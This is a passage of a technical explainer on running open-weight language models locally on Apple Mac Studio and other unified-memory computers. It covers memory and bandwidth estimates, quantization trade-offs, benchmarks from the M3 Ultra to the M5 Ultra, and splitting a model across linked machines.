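# Apple Silicon and Other Unified-Memory Computers as Local AI Inference Hardware

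## How a large language model runs on a unified-memory computer

A unified-memory computer has a single pool of memory that its central processor (CPU) and graphics processor (GPU) both use directly. Apple's M-series Mac chips have used this design since 2020, and Nvidia and AMD now sell hardware that uses it too. The design matters for large language models because they need a lot of memory and run best on a GPU. Apple has sold its desktop Mac Studio with as much as 512 GB of memory, while a consumer graphics card typically has 24 to 48 GB of its own. The Mac Studio can therefore run some models that would otherwise need data-center hardware.

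Inference means running a trained model to get answers from it. Local inference works only with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba (with its Qwen series) have released such models.

### What the memory has to hold

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. A model may have from a few billion to several hundred billion of them, and they make up almost all of the file a user downloads. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. To produce a token, the computer represents the text so far as lists of numbers, multiplies these by each layer's parameters in turn, and ends with a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

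Developers usually publish a model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. At this precision, a model's size in gigabytes is about twice its parameter count in billions (Weinbach, 2025, *A weekend with Apple’s Mac Studio with M3 Ultra*), so a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. In a common scheme, the software stores each parameter in a group of, say, 64 as a whole number from 0 to 15, which needs four bits, and stores one scale and one offset for the whole group. Multiplying the whole number by the scale and adding the offset approximately recovers the original parameter. If the scale and offset take 16 bits each, they add half a bit per parameter, so a "4-bit" model takes about 4.5 bits per parameter. An engineer at Apple (2025) demonstrated a DeepSeek model with 670 billion parameters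 that needed about 380 GB at 4.5 bits each; at exactly four bits, it would have needed 335 GB.

Quantization reduces accuracy. The loss is often small at four bits, but Weinbach considers versions at 1.5 to 2 bits too degraded for anything beyond demonstrations (this is a reviewer's judgement, not a measurement). Using fewer bits also does not always make a model faster. Benazir and Lin (2025), in *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon*, timed 26 versions of Meta's Llama 70B on a Mac. A version at 1.75 bits per parameter ran 1.36 times slower than one at about 2.6 bits, even though its file was much smaller. The most compressed formats require looking up values in a table, and on Apple's chips the extra unpacking took more time than the smaller file saved.

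A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model instead splits much of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. The idle experts must also stay in memory because the model may use them for the next token. Apple lists a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, at 17.3 GB in 4-bit form. A dense 14-billion-parameter Qwen model takes 9.2 GB, so the mixture-of-experts model needs nearly twice the memory while using about a fifth as many parameters per token.

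### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference has two phases, which place different demands on the computer. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the GPU processes them together and uses each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the previous one, so the GPU has to fetch all the active parameters again for every token.

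Suppose a hypothetical computer has a GPU that does 20 trillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second. The GPU can do about 67 operations in the time it takes one byte to arrive from memory. A 4.5-bit parameter occupies 0.56 bytes and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, or fewer than four operations per byte. The arithmetic units are therefore idle about 95 percent of the time during decode. During prefill of a 1,000-token prompt, each byte is used in about 3,600 operations, so the GPU's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. This estimate leaves out the work of unpacking quantized parameters, which Benazir and Lin found to be a bottleneck at the lowest precisions.

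Faster arithmetic therefore does almost nothing for decode. *BaseRT* (2026), a paper on inference software for Apple's M5 chip, organises its design around this difference between prompt processing and decode. Apple compared an M4 laptop with an M5 laptop, which has new matrix-multiplication units and 28 percent more memory bandwidth. Across six models, the M5 produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times sooner but generated the following tokens only 19 to 27 percent faster. These are a manufacturer's figures for its own product, but the decode gain is just under the bandwidth gain, as expected if memory bandwidth limits decode.

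Memory also has to hold the KV cache. When a model processes a token, its attention layers compare that token with the earlier ones, and for this they need two lists of numbers per earlier token, the keys and the values. Recomputing them at every step would amount to repeating the prefill for each new token, so the software stores them. For a model in which every layer attends to the whole text, the cache grows by a fixed amount per token:

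cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 in the cache size accounts for keys and values, and the KV heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cache size for Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The model has 36 layers, eight KV heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes each, so the cache takes 144 MiB at 1,024 tokens and 4,608 MiB at 32,768. With a document that long in the prompt, the cache is about twice as large as the model's 4-bit weights, which take a little over 2 GB.

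Parameter count alone does not predict the cache's size. Google's Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size, needs only 756 MiB at the longer length because 29 of its 34 attention layers keep no more than the latest 1,024 tokens. Memory use also depends on the software. Weinbach ran a 32-billion-parameter model whose 4-bit weights took 19 GB. llama.cpp reserved room for the full 128,000-token cache at the start and took about 51 GB, while Apple's MLX started at 19 GB and would have reached 51 GB only when the text reached 128,000 tokens.

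Keeping the cache between the turns of a conversation saves time because the computer does not have to prefill the whole conversation again. In a test by Yemets and colleagues, this cut the total time of the ninth turn by 57 percent.

### One pool of memory or two

In an ordinary desktop PC with a graphics card, the CPU and the card have separate memory. Before the card can work on a model, the PC must copy the parameters to the card's memory over a connection called PCIe. According to Apple, software for such systems usually runs each operation on the processor whose memory holds the data, so the card processes an array stored in the card's memory. In a unified-memory machine, the CPU and GPU share the same memory, so a programmer using MLX can choose a processor for each operation without moving the data. *Unified Memory*, a page of MLX's documentation, gives an admittedly contrived example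 in which the GPU does one large multiplication and the CPU does hundreds of tiny steps. Splitting the work this way took 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 on the GPU alone.

According to Barrios (2026), in *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon*, a unified-memory computer does not need to copy the weights after loading them from disk, or the KV cache, which can reach tens of gigabytes. Avoiding these copies has little benefit when a model fits on a graphics card, because the PC copies the weights to the card once and then transfers only the prompt and the chosen tokens. In Benazir and Lin's tests, a small model that fit in memory on every machine ran 1.1 to 2 times faster on an Nvidia workstation card than on the fastest Mac they tried.

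When a model is too large for a graphics card's memory, part of it stays in the PC's main memory, and the slower CPU has to process that part. Benazir and Lin loaded a 131 GB model onto two cards with 96 GB between them, and each token took 4.3 times as long as on a Mac with 192 GB. Unified memory therefore helps language models mostly by giving the GPU access to a larger pool, the whole computer's memory.

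The operating system and other programs use the same memory, and Benazir and Lin put the usable share at about 75 percent. Weinbach's 256 GB machine made the same fraction, 192 GB, available to the GPU. The processors also share memory bandwidth, so they slow each other down when they work at the same time. *FusionML* (2026) measured this effect on Apple chips.

Data-center accelerators, the processors that companies such as Nvidia sell for AI work in servers, mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast but limited in capacity. HBM consists of stacked memory chips wired to the processor through very wide connections. *TokenJoule* (2026) explains that the stacks must sit along the processor's edge, so the length of the edge limits how much memory fits. Macs use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, which has narrower connections and doesn't need such stacks beside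 the processor.

Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for HBM4 and LPDDR5. One stack of HBM4 holds 48 GB, delivers 1,638 GB per second and draws 40 watts. One 16 GB module of LPDDR5 delivers 51 GB per second and draws 3 watts. Matching the stack's bandwidth would take 32 modules, which together would draw 96 watts but hold 512 GB. A machine that gets high bandwidth from LPDDR therefore also gets a lot of memory, whereas HBM provides that bandwidth in less space but at a high price per gigabyte.

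The size of LPDDR's price advantage over HBM has become less clear. According to Ma and Patterson, HBM's price per gigabyte rose 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025, while that of DDR4, ordinary computer memory, fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Then AI companies began buying up ordinary server memory too. The market-research firm TrendForce (2025) reported that HBM3e had cost four to five times as much as DDR5 server memory, and expected the gap to narrow to one to two times by the end of 2026. It later estimated that DDR5 server memory has earned manufacturers more per wafer than HBM since the first quarter of 2026. These figures don't cover LPDDR, but its price has probably followed the same trend. LPDDR is still simpler to package than HBM, but it may not be cheap in 2026.

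### Two rules for estimating what a machine can do

Two rules follow from all this. The rule for memory is a sum:

memory needed ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + KV cache + working space

Here the parameters are all of them, idle experts included, and the working space holds intermediate results and the program itself. The rule for speed applies to a single user during decode. Each new token requires one pass over the active parameters and over the KV cache. Dividing those bytes by the bandwidth gives the shortest possible time per token, and turning the fraction over gives a ceiling on speed:

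maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version of this estimate for data-center hardware. It takes the longer of the arithmetic time and the memory time, then adds the delay from synchronizing several chips. For one user on one machine, the memory time is usually longer and there are no other machines to synchronize with, so the simpler estimate is usually adequate.

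Suppose the computer from before has 24 GB of unified memory, of which the GPU can use 18 GB, and a dense model has 16 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights would take 32 GB and the model could not run. At 4.5 bits, they take 9 GB. The model has 48 layers, each with eight KV heads of 128 numbers, so at two bytes per number its cache grows by about 0.2 MB per token. We assume another 1 GB for working space.

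| Length of text | Weights | KV cache | Memory needed | Decode ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few words | 9 GB | almost none | 10 GB | 33 tokens per second |
| 10,000 tokens | 9 GB | 2 GB | 12 GB | 27 tokens per second |
| 40,000 tokens | 9 GB | 8 GB | 18 GB | 18 tokens per second |

The memory is full at 40,000 tokens, and generation has slowed to just over half its starting speed. Processing the prompt (prefill) takes two operations per parameter per token. A 10,000-token prompt therefore takes 320 trillion operations, and the user waits at least 16 seconds for the first word of the answer.

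Actual decode speeds fall below the ceiling. In one of Yemets and colleagues' tests, MLX's routine for 4-bit models used about 80 percent of the memory's peak bandwidth, which would reduce the 33 tokens per second to about 27. The gap can be much wider for mixture-of-experts models. If only 2 billion of the invented model's parameters were active, the ceiling would rise to about 267 tokens per second, with no change in the memory needed for weights. But Barrios found that the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters ran only 18 percent faster than a dense 8-billion-parameter model on the same Mac. It should have run more than twice as fast if speed depended only on the bytes read per token. Choosing experts and launching many small operations probably takes time that does not shrink with the number of active parameters. The rule therefore still gives an upper limit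 for such models, but it is a poor way to predict their actual speed.

### An accelerator cap, and three meanings of inference capacity

An accelerator cap would limit how many data-center accelerators anyone may make, sell or hold. It has been proposed as a way to slow or control the development and use of AI, but no global cap exists. The cap would not cover Macs, which are general-purpose computers sold to the public. Someone who could not get accelerators could still buy desktop machines and run an open-weight model on them, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The cap would restrain less than its drafters intended if such machines could supply a lot of inference, but if they could supply only a little, the drafters would have good reason not to restrict ordinary computer buyers.

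Which of these is true depends on what "inference capacity" means. It can mean whether a given model runs at all. The memory rule answers that, and the answer is close to yes or no: the invented computer runs the 16-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits and does not run it at 16, and a hundred separate copies of the computer would not change that. (Machines joined by fast cables can pool their memory, at the price of waiting for one another.)

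It can also mean how fast the model answers one user, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth during decode and on arithmetic speed during prefill. Adding more machines does not help with this either, unless they work on the same answer. Ten separate computers that each generate 25 tokens per second can serve ten people at once, but each person still gets only 25 tokens per second.

It can also mean the total number of tokens that a stock of machines produces for many users. These totals add up across machines. Batching also raises the total within a single machine, because one read of the parameters serves several requests at once and uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Davies and colleagues modelled a group of eight accelerators running a 405-billion-parameter model. The group produced at most 86 tokens per second for a single user, but about 17,000 in total when enough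 users shared it at 43 each. Each user in the batch needs a separate KV cache, so memory capacity matters too. *TokenJoule* calculated that, at equal bandwidth, an accelerator with HBM produces 25 to 29 percent more tokens per unit of energy than one with LPDDR when each user gets more than 20 tokens per second. Below 6 tokens per second, LPDDR is more energy-efficient because it has room for larger batches.

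The choice of meaning greatly changes the count. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 GB of memory, a bandwidth of about 3,350 GB per second and an arithmetic speed of roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second. The invented computer has 30 percent of that memory, 9 percent of the bandwidth and 2 percent of the arithmetic speed. People who estimate stocks of AI hardware often count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed. By that measure, 50 of these computers equal one H100. This is a fair first estimate for a business that serves thousands of customers in large batches, but it badly understates the computer's usefulness to one person who wants to run a particular model privately, because that person mainly needs the model to fit in memory.

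## One Mac Studio: from DeepSeek R1 on the M3 Ultra to the M5 Ultra

The Mac Studio is 7.7 inches square and 3.7 inches tall. In March 2025 Apple began selling it with the M3 Ultra chip and 96 to 512 GB of unified memory. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had published R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It was one of the strongest open-weight models at the time and would just fit in 512 GB at about 4 bits per parameter, so reviewers soon tried it on the new machine.

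These tests are outdated now that there are better models and a faster chip. They are still a good check on the memory and bandwidth rules, because several people ran R1 or its close relative V3 on the same computer with different software and text lengths.

### The March 2025 test of DeepSeek R1

Dave Lee, who reviews hardware on YouTube as Dave2D, loaded a 4-bit version of R1 onto an M3 Ultra with 512 GB of memory. The weights took 404 GB, according to TechRadar's *Apple Mac Studio M3 Ultra workstation can run Deepseek R1*. By default, macOS lets the GPU use only 384 GB of a 512 GB machine, so Lee raised the limit to 448 GB with a terminal command. After the weights were loaded, this left 44 GB for the KV cache and working space, and 64 GB for the operating system and other programs.

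R1 then generated 17 to 18 tokens per second while the computer drew 160 to 180 watts, according to AppleInsider's *Heavily upgraded M3 Ultra Mac Studio is great for AI projects*. That is about 10 joules per token. At that rate, a million tokens would take about 16 hours and use 2.7 kilowatt-hours. Hardware Corner (2025) calculated that the weights of a DeepSeek model this size would fill 17 graphics cards with 24 GB each. Even at reduced speed, one such card draws about 250 watts, more than the whole Mac drew.

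Seventeen tokens per second is roughly 13 words per second, faster than most people read. But users of a reasoning model mostly want the answer, which comes after the reasoning. If R1 wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer would begin almost five minutes after the model started writing.

### Why R1 ran at half the ceiling speed

The model takes up 404 GB and has 671 billion parameters, or about 0.6 bytes per parameter, so the GPU has to read about 22 GB of active parameters for each token. The M3 Ultra's memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second therefore allows at most 37 tokens per second. The measured speed was just under half that.

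Other models on the same type of machine came closer to their ceilings. Pinggy, which sells a service for reaching home servers over the internet, collected other people's measurements in *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026). The table compares some of these measurements with the R1 result. The ceilings for the first three models assume 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Model on the M3 Ultra | Active parameters | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling |
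|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 228 GB | 3.6 | 2.9 | 81% |
| Qwen 32B (dense) | 32 billion | 18 GB | 46 | 31 | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (mixture of experts) | 13 billion | 7 GB | 113 | 68 | 61% |
| GLM-5.2 (mixture of experts) | 40 billion | 23 GB | 36 | 18 | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 (mixture of experts) | 37 billion | 22 GB | 37 | 17–18 | 48% |

The dense 405-billion-parameter model takes about 345 milliseconds per token, nearly all of it spent reading memory. R1 takes about 57 milliseconds, and reading 22 GB at full bandwidth accounts for only 27 of them. Some of the other 30 milliseconds arises because the software doesn't reach full bandwidth. At 80 percent of peak bandwidth, which MLX reached in one of Yemets and colleagues' tests, reading would take 34 milliseconds instead of 27.

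Most of the rest is probably the mixture-of-experts overhead that also slowed the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in Barrios's tests. R1 has 61 layers, and in nearly all of them the GPU must pick eight of 256 experts and run a series of small multiplications. Half a millisecond of this per layer would be more than enough to explain the gap. Qwen 32B, a dense model, reads a similar amount per token but gets much closer to its ceiling, which supports this explanation.

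Tom's Hardware also found a smaller speed difference than bandwidth would predict when it ran gpt-oss-120b, another mixture-of-experts model, on two computers. A Mac Studio with the M4 Max chip generated tokens only 1.5 times as fast as a desktop with Nvidia's GB10 chip, although the Mac has about twice the memory bandwidth.

Long prompts slow the M3 Ultra much further. Hardware Corner reported MLX results for a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same size and structure as R1. The machine generated 21 tokens per second with a 69-token prompt, 18 with a 1,145-token prompt, and only 5.8 with a 15,777-token prompt. The most widely circulated speeds came from short prompts.

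Reading the KV cache seems to explain the drop better than the lack of computing power that Hardware Corner blamed. Memory use peaked at 466 GB with the longest prompt, about 86 GB more than the 380 GB that the weights take at 4.5 bits. Some of the extra was temporary working space, but if most of it was cache, the GPU had to read around 100 GB for every new token. That would lower the ceiling to about 8 tokens per second, not far above the measured speed. DeepSeek designed its attention layers so that software can keep a much smaller, compressed cache. The MLX version of March 2025 probably kept the expanded one. If so, later software could avoid much of this slowdown.

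### How long the machine takes to read a prompt

At two operations per active parameter per token, a 10,000-token prompt for R1 takes

2 × 37 billion × 10,000 = 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations.

The M3 Ultra's GPU does about 26 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *NVIDIA DGX Spark™ + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* by EXO Labs, which makes software for linking such machines. At that speed, the prompt takes at least 28 seconds to process. The true minimum is somewhat higher because this estimate omits the attention layers' comparisons between tokens.

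Measured times were far longer. Hardware Corner reported that R1, running with MLX, processed a 1,000-token prompt at 76 tokens per second and a 13,000-token prompt at 63. At those speeds, a 10,000-token prompt would take about two and a half minutes, and the GPU would be doing only about a fifth of the arithmetic it is capable of.

llama.cpp did much worse. In a separate test of DeepSeek V3, Hardware Corner waited 888 seconds, almost 15 minutes, for it to process 8,001 tokens. On the same machine, llama.cpp processed 8,201 tokens with Command-A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters, in 90 seconds. Command-A needs three times as many operations per token as DeepSeek V3, yet it finished ten times sooner. The GPU was running at nearly 80 percent of its arithmetic speed in one case and at less than 3 percent in the other, so the chip can't have been the main problem.

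Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently during prefill because different tokens need different experts. If the software processes the prompt in blocks of 512 tokens and sends each token to eight of the 256 experts, each expert receives 16 tokens on average. The GPU then has to do hundreds of small multiplications per layer instead of the few large ones a dense model needs. It also has to read nearly all 404 GB of weights for each block, but that takes only half a second, which would still allow about 1,000 tokens per second. llama.cpp was probably limited by how it organized the small multiplications.

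Software has improved since then. Pinggy cites a community benchmark in which an M3 Ultra processed prompts for GLM-5.2, a model with 40 billion active parameters, at 214 tokens per second. That is about two-thirds of the chip's arithmetic speed and would cut the time for a 10,000-token prompt to 47 seconds. Another published run, of the related GLM-5, ranged from 78 to 187 tokens per second depending on text length, so 214 is probably near the chip's limit for such a model.

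Prompt speed matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and rereads code or documents as it goes. At GLM-5.2's speeds, the M3 Ultra could in one step spend almost five minutes reading 60,000 tokens and 11 seconds writing 200. Reusing the KV cache shortens the reading time only for text the model has already processed.

### What the M5 Ultra changes

On 25 August 2026, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra. It still has up to 512 GB of memory and up to 80 GPU cores. Memory bandwidth rises by half, to 1.2 TB per second, and each GPU core gains a unit for matrix multiplication, which Apple calls a Neural Accelerator. The M5 Ultra consists of two M5 Max chips, each made of two pieces of silicon. The link between the two M5 Max chips has a bandwidth of more than 4.4 TB per second, according to Apple's announcement of the chip (Apple, 2026).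 This is well above the memory bandwidth, so the GPU can treat the memory as one pool.

Apple doesn't state the chip's arithmetic speed in operations per second, but it can be estimated in two ways. *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5* (Zakharko, 2025) tested the same kind of matrix unit in an iPhone 17, whose A19 chip has five GPU cores, and reports about 7.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 1,000 per core per clock cycle. From this, Zakharko expected 70 trillion from a 40-core M5 Max, so an M5 Ultra would reach about 140 trillion. Apple also claims that the M5 Ultra has up to 4.5 times the M3 Ultra's peak GPU compute for AI. Multiplying the M3 Ultra's 26 trillion by 4.5 gives a second estimate of 117 trillion.

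| | M3 Ultra (2025) | M5 Ultra (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest memory | 512 GB | 512 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 819 GB/s | about 1,200 GB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | about 26 trillion | 117 to 140 trillion (estimated) |
| R1: decode ceiling | 37 tokens/s | 54 tokens/s |
| R1: shortest time for a 10,000-token prompt | 28 seconds | 5 to 6 seconds |

Actual prompt times will be longer than the minimum on this chip too. Zakharko calculated that a GPU core needs about 93 GB of data per second to keep its matrix unit busy, so eighty cores would need about 7.5 TB per second, six times what the memory delivers. The software must keep data in the chip's small, fast caches and reuse it several times, which is harder when a model splits its work among hundreds of experts. The matrix units also work best on blocks of at least 32 by 32 numbers, and an expert that receives 16 tokens can't fill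 one.

Apple says the M5 Ultra processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra in LM Studio, a program for running models locally. If R1 processed prompts four times as fast as it did with MLX in 2025, a 10,000-token prompt would take about 40 seconds. With software as efficient as in the GLM-5.2 benchmark, it could take about 10 seconds.

Apple says matrix multiplication on the M5 generation is up to four to eight times faster, depending on precision. Zakharko's measurements make this claim credible. He found gains of about four times with 16-bit numbers and seven and a half times with 8-bit integers at the same clock speed. However, he measured a phone and designed the test so that memory would not slow it down.

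Reviews of the complete computer are more mixed. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found the machine 20 to 30 percent faster than the M3 Ultra across CPU, GPU and neural-engine benchmarks, but only about 10 percent faster than the M5 Max in Geekbench AI. These results don't contradict Apple's claim, because the benchmarks don't measure how quickly a large language model processes a prompt. The M5 Ultra has twice as many GPU cores as the M5 Max and should beat it by much more than 10 percent on work that keeps them all busy, so Geekbench AI is probably a poor guide to performance on large models.

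The most useful independent results for language models come from Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio*, which tested an M5 Ultra with 256 GB of memory. One test used Qwen 3.8 27B, a dense model that takes less than 20 GB at 4 bits, to replay recorded agent sessions, which consist mostly of prompt processing. The Mac took just under half as long as a desktop with the GB10 chip and used about 16 percent less energy.

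Larger models depended heavily on the software. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fitted in 256 GB only at 2 bits per parameter and ran only in llama.cpp, which took 10 to 25 minutes to process the longest prompts. The machine had no room for the small helper model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash can use for speculative decoding. The helper guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so one pass over the large model's parameters can yield several tokens. A 512 GB machine would have room for both models.

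GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters and 18 billion active, ran better. It can guess its own next tokens without a separate helper model. When Tom's Hardware switched from llama.cpp to a newer engine called TensorFold, with a 4-bit version made for MLX, the Mac generated tokens about three times as fast on average. Changing the software and file format thus sped up decoding more than the extra bandwidth of a new chip generation could. Even well-supported models can still be slow to respond to very long documents. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis*, based on more than a month of use, warns that the first word of an answer to a 128,000-token document can take minutes to appear.

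These reviewers all used machines with 256 GB. According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026), Apple quoted delivery of the 512 GB version between late November and early December 2026, at a far higher price than its predecessor's. Speeds for models that need more than 256 GB are therefore still estimates. Pinggy estimates about 25 tokens per second for R1 and 26 for GLM-5.2 by multiplying the M3 Ultra's decode speeds by the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths.

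That is probably the optimistic end, because only about half of R1's 57 milliseconds per token went to reading memory at full bandwidth. If the extra bandwidth shortened only that half, R1 would reach about 21 tokens per second. A newer GPU should also shorten some of the other work, and better software could increase speed more than either the GPU or the extra bandwidth.

### Which models of late 2026 fit in 512 GB

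Users can raise the GPU's memory limit on a 512 GB Mac to about 472 GB, which leaves 40 GB for macOS. The setting lasts until the computer restarts. If macOS has too little memory, the machine may freeze or restart, so giving the GPU the last few gigabytes isn't worth the risk.

The table shows which models fit under this limit. The sizes come from Pinggy, which took many of them from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models. Sizes differ somewhat between file formats. Where Pinggy doesn't report a measured loss from compression, the last column gives a rough estimate based on the number of bits.

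| Model | Parameters (active) | Version for one 512 GB Mac | Size | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | "8-bit" | 169 GB | none, according to Unsloth |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion (18 billion) | 4-bit | 178 GB | probably small |
| MiniMax M3 | 427 billion (23 billion) | 4-bit | 240 GB | probably small |
| GLM-5.3 | about 750 billion (40 billion) | 4-bit, short texts only | 467 GB | small: perplexity 0.6% above the 5-bit version |
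| Kimi K2.7-Code | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 2-bit | 339 GB | large: perplexity 31% above the lossless version |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | does not fit | about 862 GB as published | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion (95 billion) | does not fit | about 1,300 GB at 4 bits | – |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | does not fit | 610 GB even at 1 bit | – |

The first three models also fit on a 256 GB Mac at the sizes shown, although MiniMax M3 would leave too little memory for macOS to run comfortably. With 512 GB, a user can run MiniMax M3 at 8 bits, which takes 460 to 470 GB, or keep the 4-bit version and use the spare memory for long texts. The model accepts up to a million tokens, but according to Pinggy, the cache for a text that long would not fit.

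GLM-5.3 is the strongest reason to have 512 GB. The 4-bit version in the table takes 467 GB, which leaves only 5 GB under the raised limit for the cache and working space. Working with long documents would require a smaller version, such as a 3-bit one that takes 343 GB. One of Unsloth's smaller 4-bit versions, which start at about 372 GB, might also work.

Models too large for memory can still run if the software reads part of the weights from the internal drive as it needs them. llama.cpp does this by default. Engadget measured the drive in the M5 Ultra machine reading 11 GB per second, about a hundredth of the memory bandwidth. At that speed, a model that had to read 10 GB from the drive for each token would take almost a second per token. Pinggy cites tests in which PCs that held only about half the model in memory generated one to two tokens per second. This is fast enough for a job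 that can run overnight, but too slow for conversation. The other way to run such a model is to link several Macs.

### What quantization costs

Unsloth measured how much quality GLM-5.3 loses at different levels of compression, and Pinggy reproduces four of the results.

| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size | Top-1 accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 217 GB | 72.6% | 4.61 |
| 2-bit | 239 GB | 78.5% | 3.74 |
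| 4-bit | 467 GB | 94.3% | 2.70 |
| 5-bit | 563 GB | 95.8% | 2.68 |

Top-1 accuracy is probably the share of positions at which the compressed model and the original rank the same token first. If so, the 4-bit version differs from the original at about one token in 18, and the 2-bit version at more than one in five. A different token isn't always worse, since several words may work equally well. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2.7 means that, on average, the model predicts the next token as well as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones.

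Both measures get much worse below 4 bits. Going from 5 bits to 4 saves 95 GB and raises perplexity by 0.6 percent, while going from 4 bits to 2 saves another 229 GB but raises perplexity by 39 percent. Unsloth's low-bit versions keep the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, such as the attention layers and the part that chooses experts, at higher precision and compress the rest more. Cutting every layer to 2 bits would probably reduce quality further.

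Pinggy concludes that 4-bit quantization is "close to free" and that users should choose the largest model that fits at 4 bits. The advice looks sound, but the evidence that 4-bit quantization does little harm is weaker than it seems. Part of it comes from Kimi K2.7-Code, whose perplexity is 1.8420 at 4 bits and 1.8419 in the version that Unsloth calls lossless. That lossless version takes 595 GB for a trillion parameters, or less than 5 bits each, so Moonshot, which developed the model, must have published most of the parameters at about 4 bits. Unsloth's 4-bit version therefore removes almost nothing. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a similar case, since its "8-bit" version also takes less than 5 bits per parameter.

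GLM-5.3 is a better test because its developer, Z.ai, published it at 8 and 16 bits, but the results don't include the original's perplexity. They therefore show that the loss from 5 bits to 4 is small, but don't show how much is lost from 8 bits to 4. Perplexity also measures only the prediction of single tokens. When an agent writes tens of thousands of tokens, an occasional bad choice may do more damage than average perplexity suggests, and only tests on whole tasks could measure how much more.

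Training and publishing models at about 4 bits reduces this problem, because users can run the original without further loss of quality. But at its published precision, Kimi K2.7-Code is still more than 100 GB too large for a 512 GB Mac, and compressing it to 2 bits raises its perplexity from 1.84 to 2.41.

### The lag behind closed models

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which their developers offer only as a service. This lag is usually measured as the time it takes for an open-weight model to match a closed one. Such comparisons generally use the open-weight models as published, so a Mac owner should expect at least this much lag.

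A single Mac adds to the lag behind closed models mainly because the largest open-weight models don't fit on it. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are all too big, so when one of them narrows the gap, the owner of one Mac has to wait for a smaller model that performs as well. GLM-5.3 fits, but it leaves little memory for long texts unless the user compresses the model more heavily.

Software can add a further delay. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 29 August 2026. Three days later, Pinggy listed Unsloth's files for llama.cpp but no version for MLX, which is usually faster on Macs. GLM-5.3-Flash had an MLX version, but its attention layers were so new that it needed its own loading program. Tom's Hardware had the same problem with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and expects volunteers to write faster software for it. Until they do, the Mac can hold the model in memory but takes many minutes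 to process a long prompt.

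## Four Mac Studios joined by Thunderbolt cables

The GPU of a 512 GB Mac Studio can use about 472 GB, so two of these machines have about 944 GB for a model and four have about 1,890 GB. Two can hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes 862 GB. Four can hold Qwen3.8-Max at 4 bits and, in theory, the version of Kimi K3 that its developer published, which takes about 1,560 GB.

Linked Macs don't behave like one large computer because the connection between them is much slower than their memory. Thunderbolt 5, the fastest connection on a Mac, carries up to 80 gigabits per second, or 10 GB per second. An M3 Ultra reads its own memory about 80 times as fast. Each GPU therefore has to work on the parameters in its own memory and send only its results over the cable. A cluster's speed depends mostly on how the software divides the model.

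### Dividing the model by layers

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds some of the model's layers. The numbers that represent a token pass through the first machine's layers, travel over a cable to the second machine, and so on. So little data travels that an ordinary office network can carry it. DeepSeek V3 uses 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 KB at two bytes each, and four machines make only three transfers per token.

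Pipeline parallelism adds memory but doesn't make the answer come faster for a single user. The model can't start a token before it has finished the previous one, so three of the four machines are always waiting. Together they read the same number of bytes per token as one machine with enough memory would, and at the same bandwidth. (With several users, the machines can work on different people's tokens at the same time, and the total output rises.)

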